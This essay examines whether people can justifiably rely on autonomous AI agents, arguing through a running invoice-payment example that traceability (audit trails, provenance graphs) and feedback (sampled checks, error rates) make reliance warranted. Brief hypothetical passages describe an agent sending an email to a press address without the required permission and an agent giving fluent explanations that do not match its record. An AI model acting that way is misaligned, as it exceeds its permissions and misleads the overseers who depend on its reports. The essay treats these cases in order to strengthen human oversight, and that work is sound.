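# Traceability and feedback as conditions for trusting autonomous agents

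## Trust, reliance and autonomous agents

Around 2010, philosophers of technology proposed traceability and feedback as conditions for trusting autonomous agents. On this view, which goes back to work by Massimo Durante and by Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf, people can justifiably rely on such an agent only if they can trace how it came to act as it did and they receive feedback on its results.

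An autonomous agent is a system that takes in information, chooses among actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. This definition does not require the system to have a mind. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, similarly describe an assistant as having agency to the extent that it can carry out a sequence of actions over an extended period towards a user's general goal, without anyone specifying each action beforehand. They doubt that such assistants have intentions.

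Suppose a company puts an agent of this kind in its accounts department. The agent compares each supplier's invoice with the company's order, then either pays the invoice or holds it for a clerk. Nobody approves the individual payments, but people have set rules in advance, such as which bank account the agent may draw on, how large a payment it may make and how big a gap between invoice and order it may overlook. Some commercial products are broadly similar. Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* describes a setup in which people set the limits, the software alerts them when an action needs their approval, and a running log shows each step.

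Wesley ter Haar, an executive at the marketing firm Monks, says in Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* that some of the firm's coding agents run for 36 to 48 hours. He is describing his own firm, and his claim that the agents made no mistakes in that time comes with no outside check. Such long runs are also far from typical. Anthropic measured its own coding agent, Claude Code, up to January 2026 and found that the median turn (the work that follows one instruction) lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one turn in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. Still, if an agent pays invoices from the afternoon until a clerk checks on it the next morning, no person has seen those payments happen.

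### What trust adds to reliance

Relying on an agent means acting on the expectation that it will do its task properly. The company relies on the invoice agent when it lets payments go out without checking them. Trusting an agent means relying on it while accepting risk without full information, though philosophers dispute whether trust requires anything more. Trustworthiness is the agent's actual fitness for its task, which does not depend on what anyone believes about it.

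Engineers tend to define the concepts a little differently. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that much later research builds on, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but still not use it, because switching it on takes too long. Experiments also show this gap. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but barely changed their willingness to take its advice. So if clerks say in a survey that they trust the invoice agent, that is weak evidence about how many of its payments they check.

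The philosophical dispute about trust starts from the role of good will. Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, observed that people can go on relying where they no longer trust. After someone has poisoned food at a local shop, shoppers may have to keep buying there and rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they had never depended on his good will towards them. On Baier's first approximation, trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". If that is right, nobody can trust an invoice agent, because it has neither good nor ill will towards the company.

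Another part of Baier's analysis applies fairly well to machines. She treats trust as a three-place relation in which one party trusts another with something valued, and the other has some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to repaint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well, because nobody entrusted him with the decor. An invoice agent that started renegotiating prices with suppliers would have failed in the same way, even if it saved money.

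*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this tradition to AI and sorts theories of trust into three kinds. On the rational account, trust is a prediction, based on evidence, that someone will perform. The affective account adds that the trusted party acts from good will. On the normative account, the trusted party has a commitment to the person trusting it and can fairly be blamed if it fails. Ryan argues that AI meets only the rational account, and that this account describes reliance rather than trust. He supports the distinction with a borrowed example. A sexist employer treats his female staff properly only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his conduct and rely on it, but it would be odd to call him trustworthy.

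Ryan also worries that if people say a machine betrayed their trust, the firms that built and deployed it can avoid blame. When the invoice agent pays the same bill twice, he would want to ask which people failed to prevent it.

A rival account of "e-trust", developed for artificial agents that deal with one another in distributed systems, holds that an agent can trust without feelings or mental states. It needs only to choose the best option for its goal. Trustworthiness comes before trust, and an observer can assess it from how often an agent has succeeded in the past. If one program buys data from another, the purchase is the basic relation between them, and trust is a property of that purchase. The buyer spends less effort on it than it would with a seller it had to supervise. Neither side needs good will. The account does not show that a person who trusts a machine is doing what one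 program does with another, and a defender of Baier could object that it uses the word "trust" for something else.

Manzini and colleagues collect further replies to the sceptics. Trust in a system may derive from trust in its developers, which Ryan can largely accept, since he allows trust in the people and organisations behind the technology. People also report trusting machines they know to be machines. This matters for protecting them, but it hardly shows that their trust is appropriate. A more interesting reply concerns predictability. Philosophers distinguish reliance from trust partly by tying reliance to regular, law-like behaviour, which systems that learn from data often lack. Reliance in the strict sense therefore fits these systems poorly, and the uncertainty of dealing with them resembles the uncertainty of trusting a person. This resemblance is probably not enough to show that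 we trust them, since a farmer who sows before an uncertain rain also faces uncertainty without trusting the clouds.

A company can decide whether to let the agent make payments without first settling whether machines can be trusted in the full sense or whether trusting them is a category mistake. On either view, it needs to know when relying on the agent is reasonable.

### When reliance is justified

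Justified reliance rests on good evidence of trustworthiness and would change if the evidence did. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives this idea a causal form. A person's trust that a model will keep to a "contract", meaning some stated thing the model is supposed to do, is "warranted" if the model's trustworthiness causes that trust. We can test this by imagining a change in the model's capacity to keep to the contract and asking whether the person's trust would change with it. The paper reserves "reliance" for automation to which users attribute no intent, but its test works equally well for reliance.

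Their example of unwarranted trust is based on a polished interface. Well-funded developers tend to build both better models and better interfaces, so a polished interface correlates with a good model. But a user whose confidence comes from the interface would stay just as confident if someone degraded the model, so their trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. A finance director who trusts an invoice agent because of its tidy dashboard may lose nothing for years. But if a software update or a new invoice format makes the agent perform worse, the director will keep relying on it as much as before.

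Jacovi and colleagues derive an experiment from the definition. The experimenter measures how far people trust the system, then changes its real trustworthiness, by making it perform worse or replacing it with something that always gives the right answer, and measures trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. For the invoice agent, one could lower a test copy's accuracy in matching invoices to orders and count how many more payments the clerks open. Jacovi and colleagues concede that methods for finding out whether trust is warranted are underdeveloped.

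The contract has to be explicit because an agent can be worth relying on for one thing and not for another. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that is no more accurate than a coin toss overall, but whose correct answers cluster in a recognisable type of case. A user who knows the pattern can rely on the classifier there and ignore it elsewhere. A company could check the claim "The agent pays no domestic invoice that differs from its order by more than one per cent", whereas "The agent handles invoices well" is too vague to check.

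Trust can be reasonable given the evidence and still fail the causal test. Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust in something that is in fact trustworthy from trust that is reasonable given the evidence a person has. They work with the second sense, since people have only their evidence to go on, but trust can be justified in that sense even when its object is not trustworthy. Suppose the company has received no complaints about the invoice agent and takes this as a good sign, but its complaints address stopped working in the spring. The clerks' belief may be reasonable given what they know, yet it fails the causal test because their evidence would look the same however badly the agent performed. For reliance to track trustworthiness, the evidence has to be of a kind that would change if the agent got worse.

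Jacovi and colleagues identify two sources of such evidence. One is the agent's observed reasoning, which produces what they call intrinsic trust. For example, a doctor gains credibility by citing respectable studies for a diagnosis. Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand the system's true reasoning process, and that process must match the user's prior ideas of good reasoning for the task. An accountant who could see that the invoice agent compares quantities, unit prices and order numbers would recognise sound practice. Someone who does not know how to check an invoice would gain little from seeing the same process, even if it were presented simply.

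The other source of trust is observed behaviour, which produces extrinsic trust, as with the doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. Here the user is trusting the evaluation, which is reliable only to the extent that its cases resemble future ones. Jacovi and colleagues list expert opinion, test sets with known answers, and data from actual use as means of evaluation. A company could have an auditor examine the invoice agent, run it on last year's invoices, or watch how it handles this year's. Data from use are the most realistic unless the cases change over time, but the company cannot choose which cases turn up, and the right answer may be missing. For example, a supplier will report being underpaid but may not report being overpaid.

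### Traceability and informational feedback

Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back through the steps, data, software and people that produced it. With the invoice agent, this means someone can start from a payment and find the invoice the agent read, the order it checked the invoice against, the software version that was running and the manager who set the spending limit.

Informational feedback is information about an agent's conduct and results that reaches the people who rely on the agent and can correct their expectations. For example, a monthly list of wrong payments is informational feedback only if it reaches the manager who sets the agent's payment limit.

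Traceability corresponds roughly to observed reasoning, and feedback to observed behaviour. The first match is loose because Jacovi and colleagues ask for the true reasoning process, which is more than a list of steps. A complete record can show that the agent opened an invoice, retrieved an order and sent a payment without showing why it treated a mismatch between the invoice and the order as harmless. The second match is closer, although feedback as defined covers conduct as well as results, and some of it can come from a record of steps.

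Buyers of agents have begun to ask for traceability and feedback. Ter Haar told Digiday that clients want to see staff's prompts and the agents' reasoning, and that a handful want a registry where they can rate each agent's work and switch agents off.

Lee and See divide the basis of trust in automation more finely, into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its past reliability. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. Feedback mostly informs people about performance, and traceability helps them assess process, but the two together don't fully cover purpose. For example, the company learns from the vendor, not from a payment history or log, that the designers built the invoice agent for purchases with a purchase order and not for lawyers'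 fees. Lee and See add that people infer one basis from another, for instance sound methods from good results, and that trust resting on a single basis can be fragile.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how much people rely on an agent and how much reliance it deserves. Lee and See define calibration of trust as the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and the automation's capabilities, and they describe cases in which a mismatch caused harm. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

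A company can rely on the invoice agent too much or too little. Over-reliance might begin after the agent handles a year of domestic invoices almost without error, when the company stops its spot checks and lets the agent pay foreign suppliers too. Some of these suppliers write 1,250 as "1.250", which the agent reads as one and a quarter, so it underpays them for weeks before anyone checks. Under-reliance is harder to notice. After one double payment, the clerks might recheck every invoice by hand, although the agent makes fewer mistakes than they do. The company then pays for both the software and the labour it was supposed to save, and suppliers wait longer for their money.

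The remedy in the foreign case is to reduce reliance for foreign invoices only. Lee and See use "specificity" for the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or time rather than to the whole system, and "resolution" for how finely a person's trust responds to differences in capability. A manager with good specificity would keep relying on the agent for domestic payments, assign a clerk to the foreign ones, and review both arrangements after the next software update. The manager would need separate error rates for foreign and domestic invoices, because a combined rate would hide the difference.

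## The argument that trust requires traceability and feedback

Durante (2010), in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, asked whether people can trust software that acts on its own or only rely on it. He thought they could trust it, and he named traceability and feedback among the conditions that make this possible. He started from a model by Castelfranchi and Falcone, in which trust has three parts: an attitude towards another agent, a decision to rely on it, and the act of handing over a task.

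The attitude comes in degrees. A manager assessing the invoice agent would ask how competent it is, whether it finishes what it starts, and whether conditions are favourable, for instance whether the company keeps its orders up to date. Durante suggests three scores between 0 and 1 for each quality: how likely the agent is to have it, how much it matters for the goal, and how much the manager can find out about it.

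The decision is yes or no, even if the manager rates the agent's competence at 0.9, because a payment either goes out unchecked or it doesn't. The manager also decides on incomplete information. Some information is needed to evaluate the agent, but complete information would remove the risk and so, in Durante's view, the trust. He imagines a mother who doubts that her daughter can carry out a task but, out of affection, wants to give it to her anyway. If she entrusts the task to her daughter, she keeps her doubts and postpones her final judgement until she has seen how the task goes.

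The agent's behaviour then corrects the prediction. A wrong payment lowers the manager's estimate and a correct one supports it. Durante thinks this requires the manager to have specified the goal beforehand, since otherwise nobody could tell whether a payment was wrong, and to be able to follow what the agent did, since otherwise nobody could tell whether it was at fault. He calls the resulting position "control", by which he means having good enough information to decide on, not power over the agent.

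### Memory and past experience

Durante lists four tenets for trusting autonomous agents: the traceability of the decision process, informational feedback, the weighing of values, and degrees of control and lack of control. He gives each a human counterpart. Weighing values corresponds to judging priorities, as when the invoice agent balances prompt payment against the risk of paying twice. Degrees of control correspond to the relationships through which people build up knowledge.

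Durante compares traceability in a decision process to memory in human experience. Designers can treat experience as a selection of meaningful data, so they don't need to reproduce what it is like to have an experience. The invoice agent might keep the invoice number, the matching order, the difference it found and what it did next, and discard everything else. Durante also describes a scheme for software that moves between computers, in which each host checks the latest move with the previous host so that nobody can delete the end of the record.

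The analogy with memory is incomplete, though, because a person's memory mainly serves that person, while a trace supports other people's trust only if they can read it. An agent could store every past invoice and use them all in its decisions without anyone in the company being able to see how.

Feedback informs a decision process as past experience informs human decisions. A buyer who has been cheated by a supplier will be more careful next time. For agents, Durante suggests that a trusted third party could register positive outcomes and share them. I think a register of successes alone would mislead people, because 5,000 correct payments out of 5,010 is a much better record than 5,000 out of 6,000. His reply to a later objection does require a record of failures. He also expects agents with the same information to reach the same decisions, other things being equal. This is less likely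 to hold for agents built on language models, which can give different outputs for the same input.

### A prediction and a norm

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2011) make a stronger claim in *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust*. They ask software developers for ideally transparency and at least traceability, meaning that people should have access to an agent's criteria and its process for making decisions. They predict that if the process is hidden, people will be less likely to trust such agents over the long run, and they assert that "humans should not trust such systems". Durante quotes both claims from the version they presented at a conference in 2009.

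The prediction that people won't trust opaque agents needs different evidence from the norm that they shouldn't. We would test the prediction by watching what people do, but the norm could be right even if everyone trusted opaque agents. The norm matters most if the prediction is false, since people who already avoid opaque agents don't need the advice.

One of Grodzinsky and colleagues' examples fits the prediction badly. Website owners can post a file called robots.txt that asks automated crawlers to stay out of parts of a site. Nothing forces a crawler to comply, and the owner can't see how it decides. More than 38 per cent of the sites in a 2007 study had such a file, which Grodzinsky and colleagues take as an enormous demonstration of trust in artificial agents. If it is, people have trusted agents with hidden decision processes on a huge scale. But posting the file takes almost no effort,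 so it may show hope more than trust. Some owners have also tried to shame people whose crawlers ignored the file, which suggests that they were watching the results.

To support the norm, Grodzinsky and colleagues imagine an agent that refuses someone a loan because of patterns it found in data from a deep recession. At best, the applicant can appeal to a person. At worst, the agent's decision is final and nobody can explain it. The lender relies on the agent, but the applicant suffers from its decision. The norm therefore has two grounds: the lender lacks evidence that the agent decides well, and the applicant has no fair way to contest the decision. These grounds are separate, because a lender could have excellent evidence and still treat the applicant unfairly.

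### Why identity and transparency replace benevolence and honesty

Earlier research on trust between people studied four attributes: benevolence, honesty, competence and predictability. Grodzinsky and colleagues keep predictability and treat competence as reliability. They say benevolence and honesty may matter in the designer but are not important traits of the agent, and they introduce identity and transparency instead.

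They state this briefly, but their discussion suggests a reason. If I know that a colleague means well, I can expect decent treatment even in a situation new to both of us. An agent gives me no such assurance, so I rely on its record, which helps only if it belongs to the agent I am dealing with now. An invoice agent with the same name and dashboard as last week may be running different software. Users therefore need to know the agent's identity, including its version.

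Transparency can partly substitute for honesty. I usually have to take a colleague's word for how they reached a decision. Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that people can inspect software for themselves, because its formal nature allows a transparency that human minds do not, though they acknowledge that deception remains possible. Their argument was more plausible for programs with written rules than it is for neural networks, whose code does not reveal the criteria behind a decision. Grodzinsky and colleagues wanted developers to limit the use of neural networks in agents, but developers have since expanded it.

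The World Economic Forum's *How to design for trust in the age of AI agents* (2026) still calls for agents to be able to explain how and why they reached an output, which it describes as "meaningful traceability" rather than full technical disclosure. But an agent could give a fluent explanation that doesn't match the record of what it did, so a company that wants traceability should ask for the record as well.

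### The argument in premises

Neither Durante nor Grodzinsky and colleagues set out their case as a numbered argument, but we can rebuild it roughly like this:

1. People can justifiably rely on an agent only if they have evidence about how it will act in future.
2. That evidence comes either from the process by which the agent decides or from the results of its past decisions.
3. An autonomous agent can change quickly and abruptly, without the people who rely on it noticing.
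4. Once an agent has changed, its past results are no longer good evidence of how it will act.
5. A process that looks sound can still produce wrong results.
6. So people need access both to the process (traceability) and to the results (feedback).

I have added the fifth premise because without it the argument would support traceability but not feedback.

People who rely on an agent need evidence about its future conduct only where nothing else protects them. Durante describes a producer who hires a band. She can sign a contract that compensates her if the band fails to play, have the band mime to a recording so that the concert goes ahead whatever state they are in, or trust them to play well live. Similarly, a vendor might promise to refund every wrong payment, or the bank might block any transfer above 10,000 euros. The company then needs less evidence about the agent, but it needs evidence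 that the vendor can pay and that the block works.

The argument assumes that evidence for trusting an agent comes from its process or its results. People trust for other reasons too. Nissenbaum (2001), in *Securing Trust Online*, lists personal characteristics, mutual relationships, the role someone fills and the wider context, alongside history and reputation. For example, we trust a pilot we have never met because an airline assigned her to the flight. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be a certificate or a well-known vendor. But a certificate is good evidence only if the certifier examined the agent's process or its results, so I think the premise holds.

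The people who rely on an agent therefore need not hold the evidence themselves. Grodzinsky and colleagues accept this for commercial secrets, which a vendor could show to regulators or consultants instead of to everyone. *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (von Eschenbach, 2021) goes further and concludes that we should make the social and technical setting of AI trustworthy, not just the AI itself.

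**Agents can change quickly and abruptly.** Grodzinsky and colleagues count something as an artificial agent only if it adapts itself, whether by changing the value of one variable or by rewriting its own code. They add that software can change several times during a single slow exchange with a person, and that it tends to change in jumps, whereas people change gradually. They concede that scholars disagree about whether human behaviour is that smooth, but the argument depends only on agents changing in ways that users fail to notice.

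How likely such changes are depends on the set-up. If a program runs on the company's own secure computer and never modifies itself, the company can keep relying on its record. If many customers share one copy that the vendor updates, the customers may not know that the agent has changed. An unchanged agent can also get worse when its environment changes, and Durante points out that this environment consists largely of other agents, which keep adapting. For example, if a supplier's software starts issuing invoices in a new layout, the company can detect the problem from a rise in wrong payments, but not from the invoice agent's version number.

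After an agent changes, people can still use results to judge it if new ones arrive soon enough, so the claim that results fail when the agent changes is too strong. Suppose the agent pays 400 invoices a day and an update makes it worse. If the company learns of errors only when suppliers complain after 30 days, the agent will have made 12,000 payments by then. If clerks check some of each day's payments the next morning, it may have made only 400 before they find an error.

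The company could also respond to an update by checking more payments for a few weeks. For that it needs to know which version is running and when it changed, but not how the agent decides. So the danger of unnoticed change justifies only limited traceability, much less than the access to criteria that Grodzinsky and colleagues want. The better reason for access is that people can use the criteria to judge, before any results arrive, how the new version will treat cases it has never handled.

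Grodzinsky and colleagues also ask how much an agent can change before a reasonable person should stop relying on its old record, but they give no threshold. A new dashboard colour shouldn't matter and a new underlying model should, but many updates fall somewhere in between.

**A sound process can produce wrong results.** Suppose a fraudster inside the company enters a false order and sends a matching invoice. The agent compares the two correctly and pays. Everything in the trace looks right, so the company learns of the loss only when someone notices that the goods never came. Feedback is less useful in some cases. If engineers can prove that no payment will exceed a limit, watching payments adds little assurance that the limit will hold.

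I find the argument convincing for agents that change without notice and whose mistakes surface slowly. It is weaker for a fixed program whose errors show up the next day. Some philosophers also think a reliable agent doesn't need to be traceable.

### How trust arises, becomes justified and recovers

The premises concern when trust is justified, not what causes it. A polished interface can lead people to trust an agent nobody has examined. Feedback from an agent's actual work cannot be a condition for trusting it the first time, because there are no results before the first payment. The company has to start from tests, other customers' experience or a small trial. This is normal on Durante's model, in which the company first decides to trust the agent and later corrects that decision based on the agent's behaviour.

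Traceability probably matters most after a failure. Grodzinsky and colleagues, writing about agents that deal with one another, want individual decisions to be traceable so that people can investigate disputed ones, undo injustices and find out what went wrong. Suppose the invoice agent pays a bill twice. If the trace shows that the supplier sent the same bill again under a new number, the company knows what to fix and which other payments to check, and later results will show whether the fix worked. Without a trace, the company could still wait for a long run of correct payments, but it would be taking a risk in the meantime.

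### Repentance and fear of sanctions

Someone might object that feedback restores trust between people only because people respond to it. A friend who lets me down can feel sorry, and a contractor who cheats me can fear a lawsuit, but as far as anyone can tell, the invoice agent doesn't feel remorse or fear.

Durante replies that what matters in repentance is the public admission of failure. A trusted third party can provide this by tracing failures, storing them and telling everyone who deals with the agent. I think repentance does more than this. When a friend is sorry, I also have some reason to think he will act differently. A register entry warns other people, but the agent will still pay the next duplicate unless someone fixes the agent. For an agent, that assurance has to come from the repair and the results that follow.

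Durante likewise defines a sanction without reference to emotion, as a loss that reduces what an agent can do. Each betrayal lowers the agent's recorded success rate, and with it the agent's chance of being allowed to act, until the system stops it altogether. The company could let the invoice agent pay up to 5,000 euros while at least 99 per cent of checked payments are correct, reduce the limit to 500 euros if the rate falls below that, and switch the agent off if it falls below 97 per cent.

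This would protect the company, but it may not deter bad behavior the way fear of a lawsuit deters a contractor. A falling limit affects what an agent does beforehand only if the agent's choices take account of its success rate. Otherwise, it only removes a bad agent afterwards. It also depends on tracking the agent's identity, since a vendor could relaunch a failed agent under a new name with a clean record. Still, the objection may be wrong to require fear, because an agent that behaved well only out of fear would be no more trustworthy than Ryan's sexist employer.

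### Predictability

Durante disagrees with Grodzinsky and colleagues about how predictable an agent should be. He thinks full predictability would turn incomplete information into certainty and leave what he calls mere reliance, which is not enough where agents constantly adapt to one another. Grodzinsky and colleagues prefer "boringly predictable" agents, and they think developers' duty to public safety should restrict self-modifying code in almost all cases.

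Part of this disagreement is about what "trust" means. If the invoice agent became perfectly predictable, a philosopher might say the company no longer trusted it, but the company would lose nothing it cares about. Nissenbaum quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner, who saw trust as merely an imperfect substitute for information, and that seems right for paying invoices.

Durante's other point, which is harder to dismiss, is that predictability depends on the level at which someone studies a system, an idea he borrows from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. A programmer who can read the code may see a program following rules, while a user who sees only its behaviour sees an agent that adapts. So an agent may be predictable to its developers and still surprise the accounts department. Even a perfectly predictable agent would have to deal with unpredictable suppliers. The company can reasonably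 ask that the agent treat similar invoices alike and hold those that don't resemble anything it has handled before.

### Whether checking replaces trust

If traceability and feedback work by reducing uncertainty, then enough of them would leave no room for trust. Nissenbaum makes a version of this objection against the idea that computer security will produce trust online. She says that guarantees squeeze out trust. Someone facing a violent psychopath in shackles, for example, may feel safe but doesn't trust him. She counts logging and auditing as surveillance, even when authorities only look through the records later, as they did to identify the creator of the Melissa virus. In a 2004 chapter that Durante quotes, she prefers an online world with pockets of high security for the transactions that need it, but not high security everywhere.

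Nissenbaum also gives empirical reasons. Trust grows when someone could let us down and doesn't, so it can't grow where there is no risk. Monitoring can also backfire, because people who feel watched may lose their own motivation to behave well. But she limits her argument to people and organisations, and sets aside trust in technical systems, which she calls "confidence". The invoice agent presumably has no professional pride for monitoring to damage. The company can also test it without taking the risk, by having a clerk approve every payment for a month. Comparing the clerk's decisions with the agent's proposals would show how the agent would have done alone, provided it acts the same way when nobody approves its payments. Nissenbaum also lists banks among the places where high security is good and even necessary, which suggests that she wouldn't object to tight checks on payments.

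Onora O'Neill raised a related objection in her 2002 Reith Lectures, arguing that people massage the truth when they know that everything they write will become public. Nguyen (2021), in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks transparency does deeper damage. Experts who have to justify themselves to non-experts may start to do only what non-experts can understand. He describes Charity Navigator, which for much of its existence rated charities mainly on how little they spent on overheads. Charities competed for better ratings by cutting internal costs, in many cases so far that they could no longer work effectively.

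Nguyen writes about human experts, but developers could cause a similar problem in the invoice agent. If the company accepts only decisions that a clerk could justify in one sentence, the vendor will tune the agent to make such decisions. The agent might then ignore a faint combination of signs that indicates fraud. In that case traceability would make the agent somewhat less accurate, and the company would have to decide whether to accept that.

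The argument applies fully to the people who work with the agent, because the trace records them too. A clerk who knows a supplier well may have a good but vague reason to hold its invoices. If she has to defend every hold to an auditor who has never dealt with the supplier, she may stop holding them. Nguyen thinks surveillance does the least harm when the overseers are fellow experts, so a senior accounts clerk would probably be a better reader of these records than an outside committee.

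It also helps to say how much openness a company is asking for. In *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, Metzen distinguishes disclosing information, making it accessible to the public, and adding ways for people to criticise it, and argues that each can backfire in its own way. A raw log on a server meets only the weakest of these demands, disclosure.

Nguyen thinks transparency works best as an occasional intervention, and that checks should be a safeguard while people develop better relationships of trust. Checking a sample fits this description. If clerks review one in twenty of an agent's payments before they go out, the company no longer needs to trust the agent with the payments they review, but it still trusts the agent with the rest.

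I think the sample can justify that trust if the clerks choose payments at random, because then the unchecked payments differ from the checked ones only by chance. If the agent got worse, the clerks would tend to find more errors, so the company's trust would depend on the agent's performance. The sample also has to be large enough. If 2 per cent of all payments are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain no errors about 36 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent of the time for a sample of 200.

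The clerks also have to sample payments made by the version of the agent now running, and they need a check that can reveal the error. If they compare an invoice with the same false order that fooled the agent, they will approve it too. If they check only the largest invoices, they learn little about the small ones. Even a good random sample will probably miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 payments. If one such error could cost the company a million euros, the company should limit the size of the payments the agent can make, however good the sample results are.

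## Traceability: recording what an agent did

A clerk who finds a wrong payment in a sample can learn where it came from only if the payment is traceable. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) compares how AI principles and policy documents around the world use the term. In its account, traceability requires more than a list of steps, because people must be able to establish how a system worked, and how and why its makers built it, well enough to explain its behavior.

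If an agent pays an invoice that is 0.9 per cent above the order, the log shows the comparison, the payment and a rule that lets the agent overlook gaps of up to one per cent. Tracing the payment in Kroll's sense also requires finding out that the accounts manager chose one per cent in March because suppliers round their freight charges. If the manager has left and nobody wrote this down, the company has a good record of the run but can't explain why its agent keeps overpaying by small amounts.

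Engineering standards require something narrower. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, a software-engineering standard, which defines traceability as the degree to which people can establish a relationship between things such as requirements and tests. It also quotes a control from NIST, the US standards institute, under which people can trace a security-relevant action to whoever the system was acting for. A company could meet both standards even if it had paid money it didn't owe.

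### Transparency, explanation, reproducibility and auditability

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) describes transparency as making information about an algorithm's inner workings available for scrutiny, including how it was developed, trained and deployed. Transparency doesn't guarantee traceability, or the reverse. The invoice agent's vendor might publish the agent's source code and test results, and the company could still be unable to find out which version paid invoice 4471 on Tuesday. The company might also keep a full trace of every payment without letting anyone else examine it.

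An explanation is an account of why the agent made a decision. For example, the agent might write "paid because the difference was within tolerance", which may be false. The trace contains the order lookup and the payment, whatever the reason for them was.

*Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) uses "reproducibility" to mean the ability of other people to repeat the steps and, where necessary, get the same outcome. If an engineer gives the agent invoice 4471 again, it may hold the invoice this time instead of paying it. She would then have failed to reproduce the payment, but she could still trace it if the record of Tuesday's run survives.

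Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until it names a policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them. A company may be able to trace each payment to the minute, but an auditor can't test its claim that "a person approves every large payment" if nobody has decided what amount counts as large.

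### The trace of one payment

Suppose invoice 4471 comes from a paper supplier and asks for 1,240 euros, while order 883 was for 1,235. The gap is 0.4 per cent, so the agent pays. A useful trace of this payment would look roughly like this:

| Field | Entry for invoice 4471 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Pay or hold today's invoices", from the accounts manager, with version 12 of the payment rules | What was the agent's task, and who set it? |
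| Model and version | Name and version of the language model, version of the agent software, sampling settings | Is this the system the company tested? |
| Context shown to the model | Text of the invoice, text of order 883, the rules, stored notes on the supplier | What information did the agent have? |
| Tool calls and results | Look up order 883: 1,235 euros. Send 1,240 euros to the supplier's account: bank accepts | What did the agent do, and what came back? |
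| Permissions | Up to 5,000 euros per payment, approved suppliers only | Did the agent have the right to do it? |
| Human approvals | None for this payment; the finance director approved the 5,000-euro limit on 1 March | Who agreed, and to what exactly? |
| Final state | Money has left the account, invoice shows as paid | What changed in the end? |

Without the context, nobody could tell whether the agent misread the invoice or read it correctly but compared it with the wrong order. A company might still be tempted to drop the context because it is probably the largest field. The context also has to include anything the agent remembered from earlier runs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, counts memory operations and messages between agents as parts of a trace, alongside documents and tool calls.

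A tool call is hard to interpret without its arguments, the values that determine its effect. A log entry that reads "send payment" could describe a correct payment or a theft. Yet Zhao points out that a September 2026 draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, lists seven minimum audit fields for agents, including the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient.

The approval field needs the same precision. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, a user clicks to confirm an email in an agent's chat window, and the agent sends it to a press address. The agent's log contains the confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions has none on file for the email. Sending it therefore violates the firm's policy, which requires a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. For a payment above the limit, the equivalent would be an approval in the payment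 system that names the payee and the amount. Even that wouldn't show whether the approver had looked at the invoice.

Industry guidance is starting to require such records. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, calls for a trace of each agent action in its control *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, including the tools, inputs and rationale. Software can log the tools and inputs as the agent uses them, but for the rationale it can only record what the agent reports.

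### The payment as a provenance graph

A list of fields doesn't show how one item led to another. Provenance standards represent these links as a graph. The most widely used is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which has three basic types. An entity is a piece of data, such as an invoice. An activity is something that happens, such as a lookup. An agent is whoever bears responsibility for an activity, and it can be a person as well as software. Part of the graph for invoice 4471 would be:

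| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of 1,240 euros (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | Sending the payment (activity) |
| Sending the payment (activity) | wasAssociatedWith | Invoice agent (agent) |
| Sending the payment (activity) | wasInformedBy | Call to the model (activity) |
| Call to the model (activity) | used | Invoice 4471, order 883, payment rules (entities) |
| Payment rules (entity) | wasAttributedTo | Accounts manager (agent) |

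An investigator can follow the relations from the payment back to the order and the rules, and from the rules to the manager who wrote them. If order 883 turns out to be false, she can also work forward to find every model call that used it and every payment that followed.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) extended the standard to AI agents, because existing agent software recorded prompts and responses but usually kept them apart from records of the rest of the work. It added types for AI agents, tools, prompts, models and model calls. Each model call links to the prompt it used, the response it generated, and the model's name, provider and settings. The researchers tried this on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent chooses control settings for each layer and each choice feeds into the next, so an error in one layer can spread. People can use the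 graph to find where the error started. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still unfinished.

The graph shows what influenced a decision. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from what supports the decision, because a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. If the agent's notes wrongly record that the paper supplier has raised its prices by ten per cent, and the agent therefore pays an inflated invoice, the graph would correctly link the note to the payment, but a person would still have to notice that the note was false.

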